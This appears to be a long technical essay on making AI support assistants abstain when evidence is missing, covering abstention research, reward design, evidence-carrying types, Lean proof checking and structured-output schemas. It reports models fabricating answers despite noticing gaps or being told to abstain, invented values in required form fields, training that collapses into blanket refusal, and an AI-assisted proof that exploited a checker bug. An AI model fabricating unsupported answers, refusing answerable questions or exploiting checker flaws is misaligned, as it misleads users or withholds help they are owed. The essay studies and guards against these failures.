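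The same thing happens without any tampering. The model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had activated the familiarity features, which partly switched off the default of declining to answer, although the model could not reliably recall his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question as well.

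The default comes from later training and applies only in conversation. When given a plain sentence to complete, the model wrote that Batkin plays pickleball. The researchers had to intervene unusually strongly to change the model's answers, so the circuit probably explains only part of the behaviour. They also studied only one model, which is now old.

### Reasoning models that notice the gap and answer anyway

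Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which gives them room to notice that something is missing. They often do notice, but go wrong afterwards.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer. One asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which such training is meant to improve. That average comes from only two pairs of models, each consisting of a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was built from. When these two reasoning models had more room to reason, accuracy generally rose, but abstention stayed the same or got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

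The written reasoning often contained doubts, but the models gave a definite answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this is because training rewards correct final answers, which favours answering over abstaining. A system prompt that described when to abstain improved both kinds of model without causing many needless refusals, though the researchers doubt that it fixes the underlying reasoning.

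Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern has persisted. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models still had a larger gap between their performance on answerable and unanswerable questions than their ordinary counterparts did. They also wrote more when they should have abstained. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved their abstention on underspecified tasks.

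Instructing a model to abstain doesn't reliably make it do so. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) tested five reasoning models on mathematics problems with faults such as a missing quantity. The models were told to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information. The best, Qwen3-14B, abstained on 54% of the faulty problems, and the worst, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on 17%. Yet by the end of the reasoning, a simple classifier using the models' internal activations could usually tell faulty problems from sound ones with more than 80% accuracy.

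Liu and colleagues used that signal to intervene during reasoning and push the model towards abstaining. Abstention on the faulty problems rose to 78% for the best model and 61% for the worst, while accuracy on the sound ones fell by less than two points. So the models already had the information but weren't using it to abstain.

### Training the model to abstain

One remedy is to change the rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the common scheme, which gives a positive reward for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty λ for a wrong answer. If the reward for a right answer is 1, λ corresponds to L, so the correctness threshold is λ/(1 + λ).

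Training builds the threshold into the model. TruthRL, for example, trains with a penalty of λ = 1, which sets the threshold at 0.5. A shop that needs a threshold of 0.85 for refunds and 0.25 for opening hours would generally have to retrain the model or use a different one for each. Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty.

Training can also go wrong by teaching the model to abstain by default. *KARL* (2026) describes how this can happen when right answers earn 1, abstentions 0 and errors −1. The training method compares several attempts at the same question. On a hard question, every attempt may be either a wrong answer or an abstention, so abstaining scores best and becomes more likely. Once every attempt is an abstention, they all earn the same reward, so the model has no difference to learn from and keeps abstaining.

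*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in models that search for information by making the reward for abstaining depend on the question. The method estimates the probability that the model would answer the question correctly if it couldn't abstain, scales that estimate by a "courage" factor, and sets the basic reward for abstaining to 1 minus the result. Abstaining therefore earns little on questions the model can usually answer. The reward is also adjusted during training if the model starts refusing too much or too little.

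All of these rewards depend on whether the answer was right. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer taken from a document, so a model can do well in training while giving unsupported answers on subjects where its guesses are often right. That may be acceptable for a quiz, but these rewards don't teach a support assistant to answer only when it has the customer's record.

Another approach is to train the model to behave permanently as it does when prompted. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained small reasoning models on a single problem about the cost of a 36-minute payphone call, which leaves out the initial rate. They used two copies of each model. One stayed fixed and had a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it was not. The other attempted the problem without the instruction, and at each token the training moved its probabilities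 towards those of the instructed copy. Ten rounds of training were enough to produce the prompted behaviour without the prompt.

Li and Gu tested the result on 744 other questions, 404 of them unanswerable. For the model Qwen3-4B, the results were as follows.

| Version | Correct on unanswerable questions | Correct on answerable questions | Needless abstentions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
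| With the instruction | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| After training, no instruction | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

Compared with the instruction alone, training produced about 46 more correct abstentions and about 11 fewer correct answers. That trade is worthwhile unless a missing answer does more than four times as much harm as an unsupported one.

The experiment also helps explain the failures of reasoning models. Before training, Qwen3-4B pointed out the missing information in nearly four-fifths of unanswerable questions, then answered 42.7% of those questions anyway. Training cut that share to 4.5%. A classifier using the model's internal activations could separate answerable from unanswerable questions equally well before and after training, so the model had become more likely to act on the missing information it detected, rather than better at detecting it. When the researchers restored the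 missing rate to the payphone problem and trained on that version, the gain disappeared.

The method has limits, most of which Li and Gu state. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, all from one family. Further rounds of training gradually increased needless abstention on hard science questions. The method also needs a model that already responds to the instruction at least partly, and it can't help when the model confidently recalls something false. A careful reading of the question is enough to spot a missing rate, but the model can tell that the status of charge C2 is missing only if the system includes the empty search result in its input.

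### How often current models still guess

Much of this evidence comes from small or superseded models, so current models should be checked too. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. The models get no documents or search tools. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. The test therefore measures how models behave when they are instructed to abstain if unsure.

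It produces two scores that are easy to confuse. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so L is 1. The "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not right, which also include abstentions and partly correct answers.

When the test appeared in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis has since updated the test, removing questions that had become too easy. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with a net score of 67. It also has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the difference between the two figures is the share of questions it answers wrongly, about 12%.

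The best-informed model didn't get 21% of the questions right, and on more than half of those it gave a wrong answer despite the instruction.

Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, which means that of every 100 questions it failed to get right, it answered about 4 wrongly and mostly abstained on the rest. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. A model that always abstained would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third with 8%.

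Which model is preferable again depends on L. If abstaining carries no penalty, Fable 5.2 scores below a model that never answers once the penalty for an error exceeds about six or seven times the reward for a right answer. A hypothetical model with only 40% accuracy but a hallucination rate of 4% would give 2.4 wrong answers per 100 questions. At L = 9, it would score 18 points against about −29 for Fable 5.2, but at L = 1, Fable 5.2 would score much higher.

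Both models answered these questions from memory, so the results don't predict how either would do when given a payment record. They do show that a low rate of guessing is achievable, and that knowing more doesn't automatically make a model guess less.

### Why a high abstention rate is not a guarantee

GPT-4o abstained on all 100 questions in Hintsanen's test, but this result can't exclude a failure rate as high as 3%, because a model that failed that often would still get through 100 questions without a failure about once in twenty attempts. If a shop receives 10,000 questions a month for which it has no evidence, a 3% failure rate would mean 300 unsupported answers. A larger test would narrow the range of plausible failure rates, but only for the questions, wording and model version it covered. A required output field with no way to express "no evidence" can also override the instruction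 to abstain.

The deeper limit is that prompts and training rely on the model's own judgement of whether it can answer. Better training makes that judgement more accurate and the model more likely to act on it, but the shop's rule requires a record of the charge, however sure the model is.

A gate that looks up the record works the same way however the developer trained or prompted the model. It guarantees only that no answer about a charge goes out without a record of that charge. It doesn't detect false assumptions in a question or contradictions between policies unless someone has written a check for them, but the model often does. Asking the model to abstain is therefore worth doing even with a strict gate in place, provided the operator measures how many good answers are lost as a result. But where an unsupported answer would cause serious harm, no abstention rate that a model has achieved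 so far justifies leaving out the lookup.

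## The lesson of type systems: values that cannot exist without evidence

A gate that looks up charge C2 protects the shop only if every answer passes through it. A programmer who adds a feature, such as an emailed summary of each conversation, could forget to call the gate, and the model's text would go out unchecked. In some programming languages, a team can use types to ensure that a program with this mistake won't build.

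A type is a category of value, such as text, number or date, that determines what a program may do with the value. A compiler translates code into something a computer can run. In languages such as Haskell and Rust, it also checks the types and rejects code that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. A programmer who tries to multiply a price by a customer's name, for example, has to fix the error before anyone can use the program.

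Tests cover only particular inputs, but a type check covers every path through the code, including those nobody thought to test. It can establish that the program searches for a record before it answers and handles the case where the search finds nothing, but not whether C2 exists, because the payment records change after the program is built.

### Making absence visible

In many older languages, a value's type doesn't show whether the value might be missing. A program usually reaches a record through a reference, a value that gives the record's location in memory. A null reference points to nothing but has the same type as a reference to a real record. If a search for charge C2 returns null, the compiler still accepts code that reads the charge's amount, and the program fails only when a customer asks about C2.

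Tony Hoare invented the null reference in 1965 while designing the types for the language ALGOL W. He wanted the compiler to guarantee that every use of a reference was safe. In *Null References*, a 2009 talk, he recalled that he added null anyway, "simply because it was so easy to implement". He called it his billion-dollar mistake, a rough guess at the damage from forty years of errors and crashes. He said the solution was a reference that can't be null, which he had rejected in 1965.

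An option type shows that a value may be missing. In Haskell it is called Maybe, and a search that returns a "Maybe Charge" returns either a charge or Nothing. Because a Maybe Charge is not a Charge, the compiler rejects code that reads its amount directly. The programmer first has to write what happens in each case.

This can be tedious, which leads programmers to take shortcuts. *Parse, don't validate* (King, 2019) describes a program that reads a list of folders from its settings and stops if the list is empty. Later code asks for the first folder and gets a Maybe, because a list can be empty. The programmer knows that this one isn't, so the code for Nothing is just an error message beginning "should never happen". If someone later removes the original check, the program can reach that error, and the compiler gives no warning.

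An option type also lets the programmer handle Nothing badly. Code that tells the customer "Yes, it qualifies" when there is no charge still compiles. Option types force the programmer to decide what happens when evidence is missing, but they don't ensure that the program refuses.

### Making an unsupported value impossible to build

King's solution is to make the later code accept only a list that cannot be empty. Haskell has a type for this called NonEmpty, which consists of one item plus a possibly empty list of others. The program checks the folder list once, when it reads the settings, and converts it to a NonEmpty, so later code needs no second check. If someone removes the check, the program no longer has a NonEmpty to pass on and won't compile.

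King uses "validating" for the ordinary kind of check, in which the program tests a value but doesn't keep the result. Parsing tests the value and returns a new one whose type shows that it passed. If the shop's code checks for a record and then sends the model's text, a programmer can delete the check and the program will still compile. Making the sending function require a value that only the check can produce prevents this, because the program won't compile without the check.

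The shape of the data can't express every condition. A payment record consists of text and numbers, and any part of the program could build one with "C2" in the right place. A private constructor prevents this. A constructor is a function that builds values of a type, and only code in the same module can call a private one. If only the payments module can build a Record, and it does so only from a database row, then every Record elsewhere in the program came from the database. King (2020), in *Names are not type safety*, considers this much weaker protection than NonEmpty, because it relies on the module's code being correct.

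This approach has worked at scale, even if it is weaker. SQL injection and cross-site scripting are two common attacks on websites in which a visitor enters text that the program treats as code. Christoph Kern of Google explained in a podcast from OpenSSF (2024), an open-source security foundation, that the company changed the vulnerable functions to accept only a dedicated type instead of ordinary text. Programmers create values of that type with functions written by security engineers. *Safe Coding* (2025), an article about Google's methods, reports that they have nearly eliminated both kinds of vulnerability there. The shop could likewise make its sending function reject ordinary text.

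### Theorems as a type

The idea dates from the 1970s. In 1972 Robin Milner developed a proof checker called LCF at Stanford. It stored whole proofs, which used up the computer's memory. For a successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep only the theorems, as Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL*. The system then needed another way to distinguish a theorem from an unproved statement.

Milner made "theorem" a type. The axioms are its only ready-made values, and the rules of inference are the only operations that produce new ones. One rule takes the theorems "A" and "A implies B" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write any strategy for finding proofs, however unreliable, because a bad strategy produces no theorem rather than a false one. *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle* (Paulson, 2012) quotes the system's 1979 preface: "all values of type thm must be theorems".

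Lean, a newer proof assistant, stores its proofs and passes each one to a small checking program called the kernel. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that storing proofs lets a sceptic recheck them with a separately written program. Lean's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person or a language model wrote it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, rejects relying on the software that prepares proofs for the kernel: "Soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term." The same reasoning applies to a support assistant, where the untrusted component is the language model.

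The kernel itself can be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it exploited a bug in the kernel. A separate checker called nanoda also accepted it, because the week-old version in use had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

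In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to keep kernels small, and added that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI model had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, a separately written checker, caught all of them. That supports having a second checker, though it doesn't weaken the case for a small kernel. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now ships with four additional checkers, including one with a proof of its own consistency.

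In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that several checkers accepted the proof and two tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement.

### The C2 case in code

The shop can treat a supported answer the way LCF treats a theorem. In the pseudocode below, a Record is an identifier that the payments module has found in the database, together with the stored details.

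```
type Answer =
    Supported(claim: Text, records: NonEmpty Record)
    or Insufficient(missing: Text)

lookup(id: Text) returns Maybe Record    -- the only source of Records
send(answer: Answer)                     -- the only route to the customer
```

The function that answers refund questions receives the charge's identifier and the model's draft reply:

```
answer_refund_question(id, draft) =
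    case lookup(id) of
        Just record -> send(Supported(draft, [record]))
        Nothing     -> send(Insufficient("payment record for " + id))
```

For C2, the lookup returns Nothing, so the program discards the draft and sends the Insufficient answer. A programmer who tries to send the draft anyway runs into the compiler:

| Attempt | Why the compiler rejects it |
| --- | --- |
| `send("Yes, charge C2 qualifies for a refund")` | `send` requires an Answer, and this is Text |
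| `Supported(draft, [])` | The list of records is empty |
| `Supported(draft, ["C2"])` | "C2" is Text, and only `lookup` can produce a Record |
| `Supported(draft, [lookup("C2")])` | `lookup` returns a Maybe Record, which could be Nothing |
| Leaving out the line for Nothing | The code doesn't cover every case |

Haskell's compiler only warns about the last mistake, so a team using Haskell would need to set it to treat such warnings as errors.

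These types also make refusing easier for the programmer, because an Insufficient answer requires only a few words, while a Supported one requires a Record. The drawback is that code that returns Insufficient for every question also compiles, even if it never searches. The type can also enforce Lin and colleagues' rule that an agent must investigate before it stops. `lookup` could return either a Record or a search report, and Insufficient could require that report.

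A search report would also distinguish a search that found no charge C2 from one that failed because the database was down. The value Nothing represents both cases. If the assistant couldn't search but says there is no such charge, its answer is also unsupported.

The payments module now plays the same role as Lean's kernel, so a mistake there undermines everything built on it. If `lookup` tolerates typos and returns the record of C1 when called with C2, every later check still passes. The module should therefore be short and match identifiers exactly. Even then, the compiler will accept a Record left over from last week's lookup.

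### A real record attached to the wrong claim

The compiler accepts this line, in which `record_C1` is the genuine record of charge C1:

```
send(Supported("Yes, charge C2 qualifies for a refund", [record_C1]))
```

The claim is Text and the list contains a Record, so the types fit. They guarantee that the answer cites a real record, but not that the record is relevant to the claim.

Lean has the same limitation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one someone intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The faulty version doesn't exclude zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it. Lean compiles the statement without an error,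 although it would reject any attempted proof.

A valid proof of the wrong statement is closer to the C1 case. Xena examined the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 of which came with Lean code. In about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with checked code could easily assume the code covered the main result.

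For refunds, the shop can close most of this gap by having the program write the claim itself from the record's fields, using a template such as "Charge [id] for [amount] is refundable". The identifier in the sentence would then always match the record. However, the assistant could make only the kinds of claim for which someone has written a template.

A looser option is to keep the model's draft and check that the identifier in the customer's question matches the one in the record. This stops the program from citing C1 in answer to a question about C2, but it doesn't catch a draft that misreports C2's own record. Having the model fill in typed fields doesn't solve this either, because an invented value can have the right type. A type check also can't determine whether a passage of prose, such as the refund policy, supports a claim, because that takes judgement.

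### Escape hatches

Strict languages provide ways around their own checks, partly because compilers sometimes reject safe code. A cast makes the compiler treat a value as having another type, so in some languages a programmer could cast the text "C2" to a Record. Rust's `unwrap` takes the value out of an option type and stops the program if there isn't one. In Lean, the keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a user can also declare any statement an axiom. Each of these makes it easy again to write code or proofs without the required evidence, much as null did in 1965.

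*What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, a pseudonymous demonstration by Sonny, provides seven small Lean files that all build. Five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, which exposes the two files that rely on a placeholder or an added axiom. Three others use misleading definitions or types, which only a person reading them would notice.

According to *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026), the usual test of an AI's translation of a proof into Lean bars both `sorry` and extra axioms. A company that needs to allow some exceptions can make them easy to spot instead. Google told NIST, the US standards agency, that its programmers seldom write code exempt from the safety checks, and that they must label any such code and have an expert review it.

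A single `unwrap` contributed to a major internet outage on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, uses a machine-learning model to judge whether a visitor is a bot. Its software reads a file of "features", the traits the model uses to make that judgment. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The software normally used about 60 features, and the new file exceeded its limit of 200.

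The Rust code that checked the file produced a Result, a type that holds either a value or an error. The type showed that the check could fail, but the programmer had called `unwrap` instead of writing code to handle an error, so when the oversized file arrived, the software stopped and visitors saw error pages. The errors began at about 11:20 UTC, and most traffic had recovered by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier version of the file. Code for the error case could have kept the earlier file in use from the start.

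Cloudflare was also running an older version of the software, which showed no errors with the same file but gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people. The zero looked like any other score, although the software had failed to assess the visitor.

The shop's programmer could make either mistake. Calling `unwrap` on the lookup for C2 would crash the assistant, so the customer would get no answer, and staff would soon notice. Falling back on the customer's most recent charge would keep the assistant running, but it would answer the question about C2 from the record of C1. Both versions compile, so a reviewer should look for fallback values as carefully as for calls to `unwrap`.

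## Output formats that leave room for "no evidence"

A compiler can check the shop's own code, but not the model's draft, which arrives as text from outside that code. Structured output has the model fill in a form instead, but if the form has no escape value, such as "no evidence", the model may have no way to report that charge C2 is missing.

### How a form rules out an answer

Most of these forms use JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A schema can make a field required, so an output without it is invalid. It can also restrict a field to a closed list of values, such as true and false, or "positive", "negative" and "mixed".

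Companies use forms because other programs depend on the output. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, warns that without a form, a model may omit fields, mix up data types or write text that the receiving program can't read. Google Cloud's *Structured output* explains that a closed list keeps out labels like "good" and "bad" when a company wants text labeled only "positive" or "negative".

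Describing the form in the prompt makes a valid output likely. Constrained decoding enforces the form while the model generates text. At each step, the software works out which tokens would keep the output valid, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest. If P(t) is the model's probability for a valid token t, and Z is the total probability of all valid tokens, the new probability is

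P′(t) = P(t)/Z.

Suppose the shop's form has one required true-or-false field, "refundable", and the search for C2 found nothing. The model puts 90% of its probability on starting a sentence like "I could not find that charge", 6% on "true" and 4% on "false". Only the last two are valid, so Z is 0.1, and dividing by it raises their probabilities to 60% and 40%. The output is a definite decision about the refund, with no sign that 90% of the probability was on a different reply.

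If a required field has no option for "no evidence", the model has no valid way to abstain, however good its judgement is. Output that fits the schema can also contain wrong values even when the evidence is there. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), models that followed the schema more than 97% of the time still got 17% to 31% of the values wrong.

OpenAI's *Structured outputs* tells developers to make every field required, and warns that the model may invent values if the input has nothing to do with the schema. Google Cloud notes that the model fills a required field mainly from its training data when the input lacks the information. Both vendors let developers permit null, which means "no value" in JSON, and Google Cloud recommends this to reduce invented values.

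Anthropic also allows null, but a request can include at most 16 fields that accept more than one type, such as text or null. Anthropic advises developers who exceed its complexity limits to make more fields required. Adding "insufficient_evidence" to a field's closed list of text values avoids the limit of 16, because the field still accepts only text.

### The same question in three formats

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested how much the format matters. Thirteen models read social-media posts that came with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. Usman then asked how people were reacting, in three formats:

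- **Prose.** The model wrote two to four sentences.
- **Form with escape values.** Every field accepted either "insufficient_evidence" or null.
- **Form with required fields only.** The model had to choose a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and supply a representative quote.

The input contained no replies, so any specific claim about them counted as a fabrication. This meant a simple program could score the forms. Prose needed a language model as judge, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model fabricated. Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus 4.8, which had 53 for each form.

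| Model | Prose | With escape values | Required fields only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
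| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5's results are the clearest evidence that a form can cause fabrication. The model fabricated in one of 40 prose answers, in none of the forms that had an escape value, and in all of the forms that didn't. In one of the latter, it reported that opinion was "mixed" and listed three themes from replies it had never seen.

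The results for the other models support the claim less strongly. The last nine models in the table are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. Six of these already fabricated in more than 90% of their prose answers, so the required fields could raise that rate only slightly.

### Why offering an escape is not enough

Adding an escape value to every field doesn't prevent fabrication in all models, although GPT-5.5's results suggest it can help. All nine open-weight models fabricated in 60% to 100% of trials even with escape values available, and Gemma 4 e4B did worse with them than when it answered in prose. Haiku 4.5 refused to fill in the required form when it had no escape values, but when it had them, Haiku filled it in and fabricated 58% of the time.

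Usman then ran five of the open-weight models under constrained decoding, with the escape values still valid. In 203 trials, the models never used an escape value on the three fields that mattered: sentiment, themes and a representative reaction. They used one 12 times on a fourth field, the level of controversy, after inventing values for the others.

Usman concludes that the models avoid the escape wherever using it would mean giving up an answer. That is a lot to infer from 12 cases, nine from Qwen2.5 7B and three from Llama 3.1 8B. The other three models never used an escape on any of the four fields.

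A simpler explanation may be the way constrained decoding rescales probabilities. Suppose the shop adds "insufficient_evidence" to its "refundable" field. Before the constraint applies, the model gives this escape value a probability of 1%, "true" 6%, "false" 4%, and a sentence saying the evidence is missing 89%. The software discards the sentence's 89% and rescales the rest, so the escape value gets only 9%, even though it means the same thing as the sentence. Describing the escape value in the prompt should raise its share, but by how much depends on the model.

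Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, found that restricting a model's output format can make it worse at declining to choose a tool. Small Qwen3 models had to choose one of ten tools or reply "None", and for 200 of the requests no listed tool was suitable. On the English versions of those requests, the smallest model correctly chose "None" 65% of the time when it could write freely and 35.5% under constrained decoding, although "None" was still a valid output. Limiting the answer to one line accounted for 6 points of the drop, and restricting which tokens the model could produce accounted for the other 23.5. Constrained decoding also made the model better at picking the right tool when there was one, so an operator who measured only that would see an improvement. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, lost 8.8 points in English and had no clear loss in Korean.

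Open-weight models do use escape values in some tasks. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) removed the correct answers from some reading-comprehension questions and listed "none of these" among the options. Under constrained decoding, Qwen2.5-7B chose "none of these" on 62% of the unanswerable questions. The same model never used the escape value on the fields that mattered in Usman's test, which also constrained decoding. Choosing one option per question may be easier than abstaining across several fields.

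Eltahir and colleagues compared this format with one that allowed "none" in the instructions but didn't list it as an option. Listing it reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions for all 11 models. Some of that improvement may have another cause, because the other format also combined the options for five questions into one long list. With "none" listed, ten of the models also abstained more often on questions they could have answered. For Qwen3-8B, the rate rose from 0% to 19%.

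How much an "Unknown" option lowers accuracy depends on the type of question. When Ling and colleagues added one, accuracy fell sharply on true-or-false logic problems but by at most about 4 percentage points on questions with four options. The questions also covered different subjects, so the number of options may not be the cause. Still, true-or-false fields like "refundable" need particular care.

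Listing possible answers may itself make abstention less likely. Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025), in *VisionTrap*, asked four models 1,500 unanswerable questions about pictures of impossible or fictional things, such as what a mechanical horse eats. One prompt listed four wrong options and the other listed none. Both told the model to return the number 5 if the answer was uncertain. These are the abstention rates for pictures that combined animals with objects:

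| Model | Four options listed | No options listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 93% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 70% |
| LLaVA 7B | 3% | 97% |

All four models abstained less when given options, but the comparison probably exaggerates the effect. The prompt without options still asked for an option number, and 5 was the only number it mentioned. LLaVA also abstained on 97% of answerable questions under that prompt, so its high score doesn't show that it recognised the unanswerable ones.

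### Instructions, field types and subjects

A firm instruction does not reliably make up for a poor form. Usman tried a system prompt that told models not to infer sentiment and to say when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the prose task, it cut fabrication from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it had no effect on four of the six models tested (GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B and both Gemma models). Phi-4's fabrication rate fell from 100% to 0% because it wrote null in every field, and Opus 4.8 resisted fabricating with or without the instruction.

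Each model had only ten trials, and a model that fabricates in all ten could have a true fabrication rate as low as about 72%. The instruction may therefore have had a modest effect that the test missed. Usman gives no results for the instruction combined with escape values, the combination an operator would most want to know about. Still, the test suggests that a company could find that its prompt works in a chat window, then lose the benefit when another team switches the output to a form.

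The type of field also matters, because a model can write a disclaimer in a text field but not in a closed list. Usman tested GPT-5.5 on 20 support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed, using a form that required the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a quotation. It chose a sentiment from the list for all 20, including "frustrated" for a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts. The model invented complaints in three cases but never invented a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead.

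"Frustrated" is arguably a reasonable guess from the ticket's other details, so calling it a fabrication is harsher than calling an invented quotation one. But the answer is still unsupported, and anyone compiling a customer satisfaction report would count it alongside sentiments taken from real calls.

Results also varied by subject. The three Claude models fabricated nothing on the tickets in any format, although Sonnet 4.6 had fabricated in 90% of its forms about social-media posts. When the transcript was present, all three filled in every required field correctly, as did GPT-5.5, so the Claude models weren't simply refusing every ticket. Usman suggests that training may discourage inventing what one person said more than it discourages inventing a summary of what many people said. The ticket form also asked for a verbatim quotation, which may have made the missing call more obvious.

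Kim and Jung found similar variation in results on questions with no valid option. GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 14% of the mathematics questions and 47% of a smaller set from many subjects. The two sets differed in more than subject, but an operator can't assume that a model that abstains well in one subject will do so in another.

Model size did not predict refusals either. Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, refused every required form about the social-media posts. Sonnet usually filled them in, and Opus usually refused.

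*PhantomFill* is by one independent researcher and uses only artificial English inputs on two subjects. Usman reached the commercial models through the vendors' command-line tools, which may add their own instructions, and Anthropic has since released newer versions of all three Claude models. GPT-5.5's jump from 2% to 100% is far too large to be chance, even with 40 trials, but the exact rates don't reliably predict how a current model would handle a different form.

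### Refusing by breaking the form

Haiku never completed the required forms, so it fabricated nothing in them. In all 40 trials, it wrote a paragraph explaining why it couldn't fill in the fields honestly. That would help a person, but a program expecting JSON would treat the paragraph as an error. Usman calls this drawback the "refusal tax".

Many programs respond to such an error by trying again, which can replace an honest refusal with a fabrication. Opus fabricated in 7 of its 53 required forms about the social-media posts. Suppose a program tries up to five times and rejects every reply that doesn't fit the form. The form has no honest value for sentiment, so only a fabricated reply can pass. If the attempts are independent, the program will accept a fabrication about half the time.

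Constrained decoding would probably prevent Haiku's refusals, because a paragraph of prose isn't valid JSON. Usman tested constrained decoding only on open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow a safety refusal to override the schema, but developers have to handle missing evidence themselves.

Opus found a better way to refuse on the support tickets. It ignored the required fields and returned its own JSON object, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal. A program expecting the required fields would still fail, but it could record the reason.

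A developer can go further and make the structured refusal a valid output. In *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a forum thread, a developer reports that GPT-5.2 filled in an invoice form when the input was empty, despite an instruction to leave the fields at their default values. The developer couldn't reproduce the fault when calling the model directly. A reply suggests letting the model choose between two forms, one for the invoice and one for "insufficient_info". For the shop, that might look like this:

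```
result: one of
    Decision
        record_id:   text
        refundable:  true or false
    NoEvidence
        missing:     "charge_record" or "refund_policy" or "other"
        detail:      text
```

This has the same structure as the Answer type in the shop's code. The choice sits inside a field called "result" because OpenAI doesn't allow a choice between forms at the top level. Having the model choose once, at the start, prevents it from abstaining on a minor field while inventing the rest. If an invoice lacks only a date, a null in that field is better, because abstaining on the whole invoice would discard good information.

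### Reviewing a schema

An operator can review an existing form in five steps.

1. **Find the fields that force an answer.** These are required closed lists, required true-or-false fields and lists with a minimum number of entries. A short script can flag them. Usman estimates that a check for required closed lists without an escape value would have caught every case of 100% fabrication in the study. Required numbers and dates need the same attention, since they have no room for a disclaimer either.

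2. **Add an escape value and a reason field.** The reason should name something a person or program can act on, such as the record that is missing. It shouldn't be taken as a reliable account of why the model abstained. When Ling and colleagues asked models to explain their needless abstentions, the models blamed the question in at least 94.6% of cases, although every question had a definite answer.

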